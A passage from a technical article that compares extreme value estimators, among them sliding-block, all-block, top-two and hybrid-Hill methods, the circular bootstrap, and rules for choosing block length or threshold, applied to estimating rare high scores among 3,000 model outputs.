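Software that treats the 2,981 maxima as independent will report standard errors that are far too small. In the Fréchet model, they would be about a quarter of the correct size, and a nominal 95% interval for γ would contain the true value only about 37% of the time, even without bias.

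For some estimators, the analyst can instead put the estimated γ into a formula for the correct variance. For the Fréchet fit the formula is 0.495γ²/k, and Bücher and Zanger give explicit formulas for PWM. In general, however, the variance involves an integral that is hard to estimate.

The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws many new samples from the observed data with replacement, repeats the fit on each and estimates the error from the spread of the results. Drawing sliding maxima one at a time would again treat them as independent. The series of maxima can instead be cut into segments of c × r successive values and drawn a whole segment at a time, which preserves the dependence within each segment.

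Bücher and Staud (2025), in *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method*, prove that drawing segments also fails, even for independent observations. The windows at the end of one segment overlap those at the start of the next, but the bootstrap draws the segments independently and so loses the covariance between them. The estimated variance is too small by

(2/c) ∫₀¹ ξ Cov[h(Z₁), h(Z₂)] dξ,

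before division by k. For the share of maxima below the level with w = 1, the variance is 15% too small if c = 2. Longer segments reduce the error, but the developer would have only 15 segments to draw from if c = 10.

Their solution is to join the ends of each segment into a circle. For the developer, with c = 2, it works as follows.

1. Cut the 3,000 scores into 75 segments of 40.
2. Copy the first 19 scores of each segment to its end.
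3. Take the 40 sliding maxima of each extended segment. Every score now belongs to exactly 20 windows.
4. Fit the GEV distribution to all 3,000 of these circular maxima.
5. Draw 75 segments with replacement, keep all the maxima of each and fit the distribution again.
6. Repeat step 5 about 1,000 times, and record how far each new estimate is from the estimate in step 4.
7. Subtract the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of these differences from the original sliding-block estimate to get the lower and upper limits of a 95% interval.

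In the twelve-score example with r = 3 and c = 2, the second segment is 35, 18, 29, 61, 54, 76. Copying 35 and 18 to its end gives the maxima 35, 61, 61, 76, 76, 76, so 76 appears three times instead of once.

Windows at the end of a segment now overlap those at its start, which replaces the covariance lost between segments. Bücher and Staud prove that circular maxima give the same asymptotic variance as sliding maxima and that the bootstrap reproduces the distribution of the sliding estimate's error. The intervals still do not account for approximation bias, so the blocks have to be long enough to make it negligible. For dependent data, joining the ends also introduces a bias because some windows contain observations that were not neighbours, but this bias was negligible in their simulations. Independent scores do not have this second bias.

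In tests on levels that one block maximum in 100 exceeds, with 50 to 100 blocks of 365 observations and γ between −0.2 and 0.2, the circular bootstrap estimated the variance reasonably well, while the simple segment bootstrap substantially underestimated it. However, in most cases neither the circular intervals nor ordinary bootstrap intervals for disjoint blocks reached 95% coverage, and coverage was worst in small samples.

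To correct this, Bücher and Staud multiplied the distances from the estimate to the interval's limits by 2.48 − 0.01k + 0.68γ, using the estimated γ. With k = 50 blocks and γ = 0, this nearly doubles the width. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the sliding-block intervals were still narrower than the disjoint ones. In 40-year periods of German rainfall data, the corrected intervals for the 100-year level were on average about two-thirds as wide with sliding blocks as with disjoint blocks. For the average yearly maximum, the two methods gave intervals of almost the same width.

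This correction needs new simulations before the developer uses it. Bücher and Staud derived it for 40 to 100 blocks and a one-in-100 level, and warn that other settings may need different factors. The developer has 150 blocks, and the once-in-100,000 score corresponds to about one block in 5,000. At γ = 0 the formula gives a factor of 0.98, which would make the interval slightly narrower even though the target is much further into the tail.

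## All possible blocks, two values per block, and thresholded maxima

Disjoint-block and sliding-block estimates both depend on the order of the observations. Two analysts with the same independent scores should get the same estimate, but they usually get different ones if they store the scores in different orders.

The twelve made-up scores give an extreme example. With r = 3, a two-parameter Fréchet fit by maximum likelihood gives γ = 0.35 with either disjoint or sliding blocks. Swapping 88 and 18 lowers the estimates to 0.29 with disjoint blocks and 0.28 with sliding blocks. The Hill estimate from the four highest scores is 0.37 before and after the swap.

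An analyst could shuffle the scores many times and average the results. As Oorschot and Zhou note, Mefleh and colleagues had already used random reorderings to reduce the uncertainty of BM estimates. Oorschot, Segers and Zhou (2022), in *Tail inference using extreme U-statistics*, explain why this works. The variance of any statistic that averages a function of the block maxima comes from which scores the developer drew and the order in which they arrived. Averaging over all orders removes the variance due to order and leaves the rest unchanged, so the total cannot rise.

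### Every possible block of r scores

The all-block-maxima estimator of Oorschot and Zhou achieves this without shuffling. It treats every subset of r observations as a block and fits the Fréchet distribution to all the maxima. The developer would have about 10^51 blocks of 20 scores, but doesn't have to list them, because a score's rank determines in how many blocks it is the maximum.

As the variance comparison showed, the ith largest score is the maximum of C(n − i, r − 1) possible blocks. Dividing this count by the total number of blocks gives the weight of that score:

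p_i = C(n − i, r − 1) / C(n, r).

Twelve scores give 220 possible blocks of size r = 3. The highest score, 93, is the maximum of 55 blocks, 88 is the maximum of 45, and 76 is the maximum of 36. The third-lowest score, 29, is the maximum of only one block, and the two lowest are never maxima. The Fréchet fit weighted by these counts gives γ = 0.34 regardless of the order of the scores.

For larger samples, it is easier to start from p_1 = r/n = 1/k and calculate each weight from the one before:

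p_(i+1) = p_i × (n − i − r + 1)/(n − i).

The recursion printed in Oorschot and Zhou's paper is off by one, and Oorschot and colleagues correct it in a footnote. Near the top of the sample, each step multiplies the weight by about 1 − 1/k, so

p_i ≈ (1/k) exp(−(i − 1)/k).

### A threshold without a cut-off

POT with k exceedances gives each of the k highest scores a weight of 1/k and every other score a weight of zero. In the all-block method, the weights instead decline gradually from the highest score down. For the developer's 3,000 scores, each score's all-block weight, divided by the highest score's weight, equals the chance given earlier that the score is the maximum of its disjoint block.

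| Rank | POT, k = 150 | All blocks of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 151 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 700 | 0 | 0.01 |

These weights turn a Pareto tail into a Fréchet distribution. In units of the scale s, the high observations in a heavy-tailed sample have a density proportional to x^(−1/γ−1). The Fréchet density is proportional to this expression times exp(−x^(−1/γ)). For the ith largest observation, x^(−1/γ) is approximately (i − 1)/k, so the multiplier is approximately exp(−(i − 1)/k), which is the all-block weight without its factor of 1/k.

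The all-block method is therefore a form of POT with gradually declining weights, although it still fits the curve for maxima. The Hill estimator subtracts the logarithm of the threshold. In its place, the all-block estimator subtracts a second weighted average of the logarithms from the first. The first average uses the weights p_i, and the second multiplies them by x^(−1/γ), which gives more weight to the lower scores.

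Oorschot and Zhou prove that the estimate of γ has asymptotic variance 0.393γ², which is 35% lower than with disjoint blocks and 21% lower than with sliding blocks. The constant has a simple form. Consider an observation at the level that u observations per block exceed on average. Its influence on the estimate is proportional to e^(−u)(ln u + c), where c is Euler's constant. Squaring this and integrating over u gives

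(6/π²)² × ½[π²/6 + (ln 2)²] × γ² ≈ 0.393γ².

The theorem covers only independent observations with γ above zero, so it does not apply to the developer's capped scores. But the weights do not depend on γ, and an analyst can use them in a full GEV fit. The same calculation for that fit at γ = 0 gives a variance constant of about 0.34, compared with 0.48 for disjoint blocks and 0.40 for sliding blocks. With r = 20, the standard deviation of the γ estimate would be about 0.047, compared with 0.056 for disjoint blocks and 0.052 for sliding blocks.

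At γ = 0, this is enough to change which method has the lower total error under maximum likelihood. If both methods share the same A, the lowest root mean squared error of all-block BM is about 3% below POT's when ρ = −1/2 and 2% below when ρ = −1, whereas that of disjoint blocks was 5 to 10% above POT's. An advantage of 2 or 3% is too small to decide the choice of method.

### Bias and simulations

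Oorschot and Zhou state their second-order condition in the POT form, for 1 − F rather than the −ln F used in other BM theory, because their estimator works directly with ranked observations. Unlike POT, the estimator is still biased on Pareto data, because it fits a Fréchet distribution to maxima. The theorem therefore requires k to grow more slowly than n^(2/3) even when ρ_POT is far below −1.

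In large samples, the all-block estimator should have the same bias as the disjoint-block estimator, as the sliding-block estimator does. But in simulations of Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom, its bias was slightly larger than that of the other two when k was small. Oorschot and Zhou attribute this to the weight it puts on lower observations. Disjoint blocks put the same weight on those observations on average, so the fitting step is a more likely cause. ML tends to underestimate γ when there are few maxima, and for this distribution that error partly cancels an upward approximation bias. A method with lower variance underestimates γ less, so less of the upward bias is cancelled.

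Variance mattered much more than bias in that case. With samples of 1,000, the all-block estimator had clearly lower mean squared error than the other two over the whole range of k. With 3 to 5 degrees of freedom, its advantage shrank until the three methods were almost indistinguishable. Oorschot and Zhou then used Burr distributions to vary γ and ρ separately. The all-block estimator had the lowest error when ρ was −1, at each value of γ they tried, but the methods performed similarly when ρ was −1/2 or −2. The all-block estimator did at least as well as the others on Fréchet and Pareto data. None of these simulations included the Hill estimator, so they show an improvement within BM but don't compare BM with POT.

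Plots of the estimate against k were also smoother than with disjoint or sliding blocks.

Ignoring the order of the observations can make estimates worse if the order contains information. Oorschot and Zhou multiplied half the observations in each sample by 2 or 5. When the multiplied observations formed the second half of the sample, the all-block estimator did much better than the other two. When they alternated with the rest and the factor was 5, disjoint blocks did best, because every block then contained equal numbers of both kinds. A developer whose prompts come from two categories could get the same balance by alternating between the categories.

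### Extreme U-statistics

A U-statistic averages a function, called the kernel, over every subset of the sample of a given size. Oorschot and colleagues study U-statistics in which the subset size grows with the sample size and the kernel uses only the few largest values in each subset. They call these extreme U-statistics and describe them as intermediate between BM and POT.

The main addition is an estimator for any real γ that does not change when the analyst shifts or rescales the scores. Such a kernel needs at least three values per block, because shifting and rescaling can turn any two different values into 0 and 1. For the three largest values y₁ > y₂ > y₃, the kernel is

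K = ln{(y₁ − y₂)² / [(y₁ − y₃)(y₂ − y₃)]}.

A large gap between the largest and second-largest values in a block, relative to the gap between the second- and third-largest, indicates a heavy tail. An estimate of γ from a single block is very imprecise. Among the twelve scores, the block 88, 93, 40 gives −4.62 and the block 61, 54, 76 gives 0.38. But if the data follow a GP distribution, the average over all blocks is an unbiased estimate of γ for any block size of at least three. The average has an explicit formula in terms of the logarithms of the gaps between ranked observations, so computing it doesn't require a search algorithm, which might fail.

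Oorschot and colleagues compared this estimator with POT fitted by ML. They used three exceedances per block for POT because the estimator's kernel uses three values. The table gives both variance constants relative to the number of blocks.

| γ | Extreme U-statistic | POT with ML, three exceedances per block |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

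The two are equal near γ = −0.25. At γ = 0, 50 blocks of 60 scores would give the developer a standard deviation of about 0.071, compared with 0.082 for ML with 150 exceedances. But the U-statistic uses more than 150 scores, because different subsets have different top three scores.

Samples of 10,000 from GP distributions produced the same pattern. The U-statistic had lower error than ML at γ = 0 and γ = 0.5 for most block sizes, and higher error at γ = −0.5. On other distributions, its lowest error was competitive with ML's and sometimes below it. In simulations with Burr data, its bias was smaller than ML's when ρ was very negative and larger when ρ was close to zero.

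For a capped score with a strongly negative γ, ML remains the better choice. When γ is less negative, the U-statistic is a useful check on an ML fit. The U-statistic estimates only γ, so the developer would still need estimates of the scale and threshold to calculate a high quantile.

### The two largest values in each block

Another way to use more of the data in each block is to keep the second largest value as well. Hydrologists have fitted models to the several largest values of each year for decades, usually assuming that the observations are independent. In *Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics*, Bücher and Haufs study the case of two values and a heavy tail and find that the independence assumption matters.

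Let w = (y/s)^(−1/γ), which for independent data is the average number of observations per block above the level y. The largest value in a block is below y if no observation exceeds y, which has probability e^(−w). The second largest is below y if at most one observation exceeds y, which has probability e^(−w)(1 + w). Both probabilities depend on the same two parameters, γ and s, so the second largest value adds information about them.

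In dependent data, extremes often cluster. The storm that produces a year's highest value may also produce its second highest. If π₁ is the share of clusters that contain only one extreme value, the second probability becomes e^(−w)(1 + π₁w), with w now defined by the scale of the block maxima. A fit that assumes independence uses π₁ = 1. Bücher and Haufs prove that its estimate of γ then converges to a value that is too high, unless the true π₁ is 0 or 1. By their equations, the error is about 5.5% when the true π₁ is 0.5, and more data does not reduce it. When the true π₁ is 0, the estimate of γ is correct but the estimated scale is too large by a factor of 2^γ.

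Their correction has three steps.

1. Fit the model for independent data to the two largest values of each block.
2. Estimate π₁ from shorter blocks. For each pair of blocks, check whether exactly one value in the second exceeds the maximum of the first. Multiply the proportion of pairs for which this holds by 4, and cap the result at 1.
3. Use the estimate of π₁ to calculate the theoretical error, and remove it from the fitted γ and scale.

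For independent data, the highest value in a combined pair of blocks comes from the second block and the next highest from the first in about a quarter of pairs, so the factor of 4 makes the estimate close to 1. The developer's scores are independent, so steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary.

For independent data, estimating γ from the two largest values in each block gives an asymptotic variance of 0.358γ² with disjoint blocks and 0.304γ² with sliding blocks. The sliding-block variance is half that of the disjoint estimator that uses only maxima and 22% below that of the all-block estimator. These variances are per block, and each block supplies two values, so the disjoint top-two estimator has a constant of 0.716 per value kept, higher than the 0.608 for maxima alone.

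The second value also increases bias, because it lies lower in the distribution. In a calculation with γ = 0.2 and ρ = −1, Bücher and Haufs found that maxima alone gave lower error with short blocks, while the top-two estimators did better with long ones. When each estimator used its own best block size, the mean squared error of the sliding top-two estimator was about 75% of that of disjoint maxima. With blocks of 30 observations, the top-two estimators did better up to about 200 blocks. With blocks of 365, they did better for every number of blocks considered, up to 10,000.

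The simulations used Pareto-distributed observations with γ = 1, either independent or serially dependent, and 1,000 runs per setting. With blocks fixed at 100 observations, the sliding top-two estimator had the lowest error for the tail index 1/γ in every case. The all-block estimator came third on independent data and last on dependent data. When Bücher and Haufs fixed the sample at 10,000 observations and varied the block size, the sliding top-two estimator reached the lowest error on independent data. The all-block estimator reached the lowest error in one dependent model, where its bias happened to pass through zero at a short block size, but it did worse in another.

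Dependence weakened the top-two estimators of the level that one block maximum in 100 exceeds, because they estimate the scale less well. Taking γ from the top-two fit and the scale from sliding maxima gave the lowest error in most settings. Bücher and Haufs applied this combination to daily rainfall at Köln-Stammheim in Germany, where records begin in 1945. Its 95% interval for the 100-year level was 42 mm wide, compared with 74 mm for disjoint maxima and 60 mm for sliding maxima. They computed the intervals with the circular bootstrap, which they tested by simulation but have not proved valid for top-two estimators.

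### Hill applied to the largest block maxima

The hybrid-Hill estimator of Neves and Xu instead discards most of the block maxima. It takes the maxima of k disjoint blocks, keeps only the k₀ largest and applies the Hill formula to them, with the next largest maximum as the threshold. When the block size r is 1, every observation is its own block maximum and the result is the ordinary Hill estimator.

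In their first simulation, Neves and Xu drew 1,000 samples of 10,000 Pareto observations with γ = 1/4 and varied the block size from 1 to 100. They compared the hybrid estimator, which used the top 25% of the block maxima, with a GEV distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to all of the maxima. They present the results as an early sign of what the hybrid approach can achieve.

The hybrid does better than the full GEV fit because it has fewer parameters to estimate. Blocks of 20 give 500 maxima, of which the hybrid keeps 125. Large-sample formulas give it a standard deviation of about 0.022 and a bias of about 0.018, for a root mean squared error of roughly 0.03, compared with about 0.04 for the full GEV fit. But a two-parameter Fréchet fit to all 500 maxima has an error of only about 0.012, so when the models are equally simple, discarding three-quarters of the maxima makes the estimate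 much worse on these data.

Neves and Xu claim that their approach unifies BM and POT. They prove that the hybrid estimator has asymptotic variance γ²/k₀, the same as the Hill estimator with k₀ exceedances. But their conditions require k₀ to grow more slowly than the cube root of k, the number of blocks. For 500 blocks, the cube root is about 8. A Hill estimator with k₀ = 8 uses the nine highest observations in the sample, eight as exceedances and one as the threshold. These fall in nine different blocks about 93% of the time, and the hybrid estimator then uses the same observations and gives the same estimate. The probability that the two estimators agree approaches 1 as the sample grows.

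The theorem shows that BM turns into POT when the analyst keeps only a handful of the largest maxima. It does not cover the top 25% used in the simulation, where a bias of about 7% of γ remains however many blocks there are. Neves and Xu propose a version with reduced bias, which had lower error than the GEV fit over a wide range of k₀ for several distributions in simulations with 250 blocks of 20. The all-block weights connect the two methods more closely because they express a fit to every block maximum as a weighted fit to the highest observations.

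The hybrid estimator is most useful when an archive holds only maxima and the lowest ones look unrepresentative, such as the maxima of very dry months in a study of extreme rainfall. The developer has all 3,000 scores and gains nothing by forming blocks before applying a threshold.

### Comparing the heavy-tail estimators

The table gives the asymptotic variance of each estimator of a positive γ for independent data, in units of γ² and for the same k. For Hill, k is the number of exceedances, and for the other estimators it is the number of blocks, n/r. The hybrid estimator has no row because its variance is that of Hill with k₀ in place of k.

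| Estimator | Variance × k/γ² | Exceedances Hill needs to match k = 150 | Lowest root mean squared error relative to Hill, ρ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 1 | 150 | 1.00 |
| Disjoint maxima | 0.608 | 247 | 1.08 |
| Sliding maxima | 0.495 | 303 | 1.02 |
| All block maxima | 0.393 | 382 | 0.97 |
| Top two, disjoint | 0.358 | 419 | 1.05 |
| Top two, sliding | 0.304 | 493 | 1.01 |

The estimators use different amounts of data at the same k, so Hill's much higher variance in the table does not show that it is the worst estimator. With k = 150, the all-block estimator also gives weight to scores ranked 200th or 300th, and the top-two estimators keep up to two values from each block. Hill can use those scores too if the analyst lowers the threshold.

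The bias from a lower threshold limits Hill, but the other estimators have more bias at a given k. When ρ = −1/2, the bias multiplier is 0.67 for Hill, 0.99 for the three estimators based on maxima and 1.22 for the two top-two estimators. The last column combines these multipliers with the variances and gives each estimator its own best k. Hill's best k is 2.4 times that of the all-block estimator and 3.3 times that of the sliding top-two estimator. The variances span a more than threefold range, but the root mean squared errors span only about 11%, and Hill ranks second of the six.

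## Choosing the block length or the threshold

The best k depends on properties of the tail that the analyst does not know. Suppose the approximation error for the Hill estimator is A(t) = γβt^ρ. With n = 3,000 and β = 0.5, the best k is 164 exceedances if ρ = −1/2 and 416 if ρ = −1. The analyst can estimate β and ρ from the data, but must first choose how many of the highest values to use. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison judge estimates of ρ far too noisy to be useful, and find that fixing ρ at a negative value gives more stable results.

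### Looking for a stable region

Many analysts instead plot the estimates against k and look for a range where they hardly change. Bücher and Zhou say the usual practice is to take k from the first such range.

Both limiting distributions justify looking for a threshold or block length above which the estimates of γ are stable. If the excesses over t follow a GP distribution with scale σ, the excesses over any higher level v follow one with the same γ and scale σ + γ(v − t). The estimates of γ should then be roughly constant for thresholds above t, and the average excess over v should be roughly linear in v. For BM, if the maxima of r observations follow a GEV distribution with location b and scale a, the maxima of blocks c times as long follow one with the same γ, scale a·c^γ and location b + a(c^γ − 1)/γ, or b + a ln c when γ = 0.

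A plot can also look stable by chance, because neighbouring estimates use mostly the same data. For ML fits to exact GP data, the estimates of γ from 150 and 180 exceedances have a correlation of √(150/180), or 0.91. At γ = 0, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.08, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.03. The plot can therefore stay level over a range of thresholds at a value well away from the true γ.

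Estimates can also be biased yet change little with the threshold. Belzile and Davison fitted GP distributions to ten million normal exceedances, which left almost no sampling error. The estimate of γ was −0.123 for the top 10% of values, −0.117 for the top 5% and −0.088 for the top 1%. A developer with 3,000 normal scores would see no clear trend in such estimates and could easily mistake them for the limiting value of γ, which is zero.

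Their main real example, which is close to the developer's in size, is a set of 3,311 summer rainfall totals above 2 mm from Padova in Italy. By eye, the plot of average excesses seems to straighten near 50 mm, which fewer than 40 totals exceed. An automatic rule that fits straight lines to the same plot gave a threshold of 13.6 mm, which 663 totals exceed.

It helps to plot the quantity of interest as well as γ. In the Padova data, the ML estimates of γ varied considerably with the threshold, but the estimated 100-year rainfall hardly changed, because errors in the estimated γ and scale partly cancel.

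### The cost of longer blocks

Longer blocks reduce bias, so an analyst in doubt might lengthen them as a precaution. In *How Long Should a Block Be?*, Belzile and Davison calculate what this costs. They assume that the observations follow a GEV distribution exactly, so that every block length is free of bias, and replace each block of r observations by its maximum. The overall efficiency relative to the full sample is

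r^(−(1 + 2γ/3)).

The efficiency is the cube root of the ratio of the determinants of the two covariance matrices, which combines the losses for location, scale and shape. At γ = 0 it is 1/r, the same as if the analyst had kept one observation in r at random. For blocks of ten, the efficiency is 10% at γ = 0, 7% at γ = 0.2 and 14% at γ = −0.2. The loss is greater for heavy tails because more of the information about the tail lies in the values below the maximum.

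Keeping only the maxima loses much less precision for some quantities than for others. With blocks of 12, a confidence interval for the scale from the full sample is about 0.12 times as long as one from the maxima. The ratio is 0.29 for γ and between 0.7 and 0.8 for the level that one observation in 20 exceeds. The maxima estimate this level well because it lies within their range, whereas estimating the original location and scale from them requires extrapolating to lower values.

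Belzile and Davison conclude that analysts should use the shortest blocks that give stable results. Their argument is strongest when the goal is to estimate the parameters themselves. If the developer doubled the blocks from 20 to 40 scores, the standard deviation of the estimate of γ would rise by 41%, but at γ = 0 the standard deviation of the estimated once-in-100,000 score would rise by only about 19%. A developer who suspects that blocks of 20 are too short can therefore use somewhat longer ones without making the estimate of that score much less precise.

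### A test of block length

Belzile and Davison find the shortest adequate blocks by testing whether the maxima of longer blocks follow the GEV distribution that the shorter blocks imply. The test has four steps.

1. Take the maxima of blocks of r observations and collect them into groups of c successive maxima. The largest value in each group is the maximum of cr observations.
2. Fit a single GEV distribution to all the maxima.
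3. Fit the data again, letting the largest value in each group have different parameters from those that the formulas for longer blocks imply. The other c − 1 values still follow the original GEV distribution, cut off at the largest.
4. Compare twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. A large gain is evidence that blocks of r are too short.

The second fit can take three forms:

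- With one extra parameter, γ stays the same, and the location and scale are those of the maximum of ωc values instead of c. The test is whether ω = 1.
- With two, γ stays the same but the location and scale can change independently.
- With three, γ can change as well.

Annual and two-year blocks gave similar results for maximum flows of the River Thames. The GEV fit to 142 annual maxima implied a location of 342 and a scale of 92 for two-year maxima, while a direct fit to the two-year maxima gave 338 and 97. Both fits gave γ = −0.06, and none of the three versions of the test rejected annual blocks.

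Belzile and Davison simulated 25, 50 or 100 groups of 2, 5 or 10 values, with 2,000 replications per setting. In one scenario, the largest value in each group came from a GEV distribution with a higher location and a smaller scale. In the other two, the GEV parameters changed as they would for maxima of longer blocks of normal or Weibull observations. The one-parameter version detected departures most often in all three scenarios, including the first, where its assumption about how the parameters change was wrong. It had high power even with 25 pairs.

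The three-parameter version rejected adequate blocks too often. With 25 pairs drawn from a GEV approximation to normal maxima, its rejection rate was 8.8% instead of the intended 5%, compared with 5.8% for the one-parameter version.

Passing the preferred one-parameter version of the test does not guarantee accurate extrapolation. Belzile and Davison simulated samples of 100 groups of ten values, where each value was the maximum of 30 normal observations. Although these maxima do not follow a GEV distribution exactly and each sample represented 30,000 observations, the test rejected only 5.9% of the samples. They point out that small discrepancies grow when an analyst extrapolates to much longer blocks.

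### Wind gusts and rainfall

Their main application uses 921 daily maximum wind gusts from Cheeseboro, California, recorded between 1 January and 1 February in 1996 to 2026. The table gives the p-values for comparing each block length with one twice as long.

| Block length | One extra parameter | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 days | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
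| 4 days | 0.383 | 0.546 | 0.160 |
| 8 days | 0.137 | 0.318 | 0.430 |

All three versions reject blocks of one and two days and accept blocks of four. The fit to single days suggested 50-year maxima far above the highest recorded gust of 92 miles per hour, whereas the fit to four-day blocks gave an estimated median of 87 miles per hour for the 50-year maximum, with a 95% interval from 83 to 105.

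The evidence against two-day blocks is weaker than Belzile and Davison suggest. They report strong evidence against them in comparisons with blocks two and four times as long. But when they compared two-day with eight-day blocks, only the three-parameter version of the test rejected the null hypothesis. The p-values for the one- and two-parameter versions were 0.13 and 0.30.

An ordinary check of fit may not be enough, as rainfall at Abisko in Sweden shows. Plots of the fitted distribution showed no problem with weekly maxima, but the test rejected them in favour of 28-day maxima, with p-values below 0.001. The test did not reject 28-day blocks against whole summers. The estimated chance that a summer's rainfall passes a landslide threshold was 0.9% with 28-day blocks (upper limit of the 95% interval 3.1%) and 0.8% with whole summers (upper limit 3.0%). Using 28-day blocks instead of whole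 summers tripled the number of maxima but hardly changed the upper limit, which fits the earlier finding that longer blocks lose little precision for some quantities.

Belzile and Davison recommend starting with the shortest reasonable blocks and lengthening them until the test first accepts. If a block length is adequate, so is every longer one, which lets the procedure control the overall error rate. The developer could compare blocks of 5 with 10, then 10 with 20 and 20 with 40. These comparisons use 300, 150 and 75 pairs. The test therefore loses power as the blocks grow, and it may accept a block length partly because few data remain. Shuffling independent scores also changes the pairs and therefore the p-values.

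### Rules for choosing a threshold

Analysts have many more rules for POT. Belzile and Davison review over 40, which fall into four broad families:

- Stability rules automate the plots described above, for instance by choosing the threshold above which the average excesses lie closest to a straight line.
- Extended models add flexibility near the threshold. One replaces the GP distribution function H(y) with H(y)^κ, which reduces to H(y) when κ = 1. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold at which the data are consistent with κ = 1. The estimate of κ is strongly correlated with those of γ and the scale, so the extra parameter makes all three much less certain.
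- Goodness-of-fit rules compare the observed exceedances with the fitted GP distribution. Some choose the threshold with the smallest discrepancy, while others test one threshold after another. The successive tests reuse the same data, which makes their combined error rate hard to control.
- Hill-based rules minimise an estimate of mean squared error. Some put estimates of β and ρ into the formula for the best k. Others draw smaller samples from the data, find the best k for those and scale it up.

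These rules gave very different answers when applied to the Padova rainfall. The first four rows of the table use ML fits of the GP distribution, and the last two use the Hill estimator.

| Rule | Exceedances | Estimated γ | 100-year level (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightest line of average excesses | 663 | 0.08 | 110 |
| Extended GP model | 360 | 0.13 | 115 |
| Match of rank-weighted averages | 100 | 0.24 | 125 |
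| Largest gap between observed and fitted distributions | 34 | 0.09 | 117 |
| Error estimated by resampling | 131 | 0.32 | 147 |
| Least fluctuation in the Hill estimates | 548 | 0.51 | 348 |

For these data, the 100-year level depended more on the estimator than on the threshold. The rules that used ML gave levels from only 108 to 125 mm, even though the number of exceedances varied almost twentyfold. The Hill-based rules gave levels from 107 mm, with a single exceedance, to 348 mm. Belzile and Davison write that the Hill-based levels were mostly lower than the ML ones, but in their tables 14 of the 19 Hill-based levels are above the highest ML estimate.

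They also compared 18 threshold rules that use ML to estimate the level that one observation in 1,000 exceeds, using samples of 2,000 from 16 distributions. Most rules tended to choose the lowest threshold available, which kept the top 20% of the data. For GP data with γ = −0.15, the rules' errors were typically 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as those of a benchmark that used the true level to find the best threshold. The rules differed little on these data, but no rule did best on every distribution.

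Low thresholds may work less well for the developer than in these results, because the developer has to extrapolate further beyond the data. A sample of 2,000 contains on average two observations above the simulated target, whereas the expected number of the developer's 3,000 scores above the once-in-100,000 level is only 0.03. Approximation errors that are harmless at the simulated target can matter at this more extreme level.

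Belzile and Davison conclude that no approach is entirely satisfactory. The data usually change gradually from ordinary to extreme behaviour, so there is no correct threshold.

### Bias correction

An analyst can also estimate the bias and subtract it, which makes a larger k usable. Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2026), in *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators*, compare several such corrections for heavy tails. The simplest multiplies the Hill estimate by

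1 − [β̂/(1 − ρ̂)](n/k)^ρ̂,

where β̂ and ρ̂ are estimates of β and ρ. The Hill estimator has a bias of about A(n/k)/(1 − ρ), and the correction removes this leading term. In large samples it does not increase the variance, provided that β̂ and ρ̂ are accurate enough.

The remaining bias is of order A² instead of A, so the best k grows faster with the sample size.

| ρ | Growth of best k, plain Hill | Growth of best k, corrected Hill |
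|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | n^(1/2) = 55 | n^(2/3) = 208 |
| −1 | n^(2/3) = 208 | n^(4/5) = 605 |

The values for n = 3,000 again leave out the constants. Bücher and Zhou add that the corrected estimates usually vary less with k, so the exact choice of k matters less.

The difficulty is again estimating β and ρ, which the theory requires the analyst to do from many more exceedances than the corrected estimator uses. If that estimator uses 600 of the developer's 3,000 scores, β̂ and ρ̂ would have to come from a large part of the sample, including many ordinary outputs. Belzile and Davison's doubts about estimating ρ are therefore hard to dismiss at this sample size. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues also propose versions that alter the remaining bias without adding parameters, but they find that performance depends on the distribution and that no class of corrections is best for every model and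 threshold. All of these corrections require a positive γ, so they can't be used for capped scores.

When Bücher and Zhou wrote their review, they knew of no comparable work on choosing k or correcting bias for BM. The block-length test now partly addresses the choice of k. For bias, Neves and Xu offer a corrected version of their hybrid-Hill estimator, which uses only the k₀ largest block maxima. The corrected version combines the hybrid estimate with a rougher one from the ratio of two ranked maxima. It requires a positive γ, and the analyst has to choose k₀ much as a POT analyst chooses a threshold. For many common distributions, the bias of the uncorrected version is negligible only if k₀ is well below k^(2/3), which is 28 for 150 blocks. Neither method corrects the bias of a full GEV fit, the form of BM that suits capped scores.

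### How finely the developer can adjust each method

With 3,000 distinct scores, a POT analyst can raise k one exceedance at a time, but BM allows only whole-number block lengths. Blocks of 20 give 150 maxima and use every score. Blocks of 19 give 157 maxima and force the developer to drop 17 scores, while blocks of 21 give 142 and force the developer to drop 18. The number of maxima changes in larger steps as the blocks get shorter: blocks of 5, 4 and 3 give 600, 750 and 1,000 maxima.

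Changing the block length r by one matters little around k = 150, where moving from 20 to 21 changes the standard deviation by less than 3%, but moving from 5 to 4 changes it by about 11%. The block-length test requires larger steps, because it can compare blocks of 20 with blocks of 40 or 60 but not 30. Sliding blocks make the estimates change more smoothly with r, but the standard form of the test does not cover them.

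Rounding can remove much of POT's advantage. If the grader gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, many outputs will share a score, and lowering the threshold by one point could add dozens of exceedances. For either method, an analyst using maximum likelihood can treat a score of 80 as a value between 79.5 and 80.5. This avoids treating tied scores as exact but does not make more thresholds available.

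### Reporting the uncertainty from the choice

An ordinary confidence interval assumes the analyst fixed k before seeing the data. If another reasonable k would have given a noticeably different estimate, the interval is too narrow.

One remedy is to average over several thresholds. Belzile and Davison describe a Bayesian method that leaves out one observation at a time and measures how well the fit at each threshold predicts it. The method compares thresholds only on predictions of values above the same high level, and gives those that predict better more weight in the final estimate. For Padova, this gave a 100-year level of 119 mm. The method was competitive in every simulated scenario, though the weights were often nearly equal across thresholds.

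The combined variance is the weighted average of the variances at each threshold, plus the variance of the estimates around their weighted mean. Suppose the developer's estimates of the once-in-100,000 score at two thresholds differ by 3 scale units, and each has a standard deviation of 2.4. With equal weights, the combined standard deviation is √(2.4² + 1.5²), or about 2.8. The same calculation works for different block lengths, but it does not account for bias that all the fits share.

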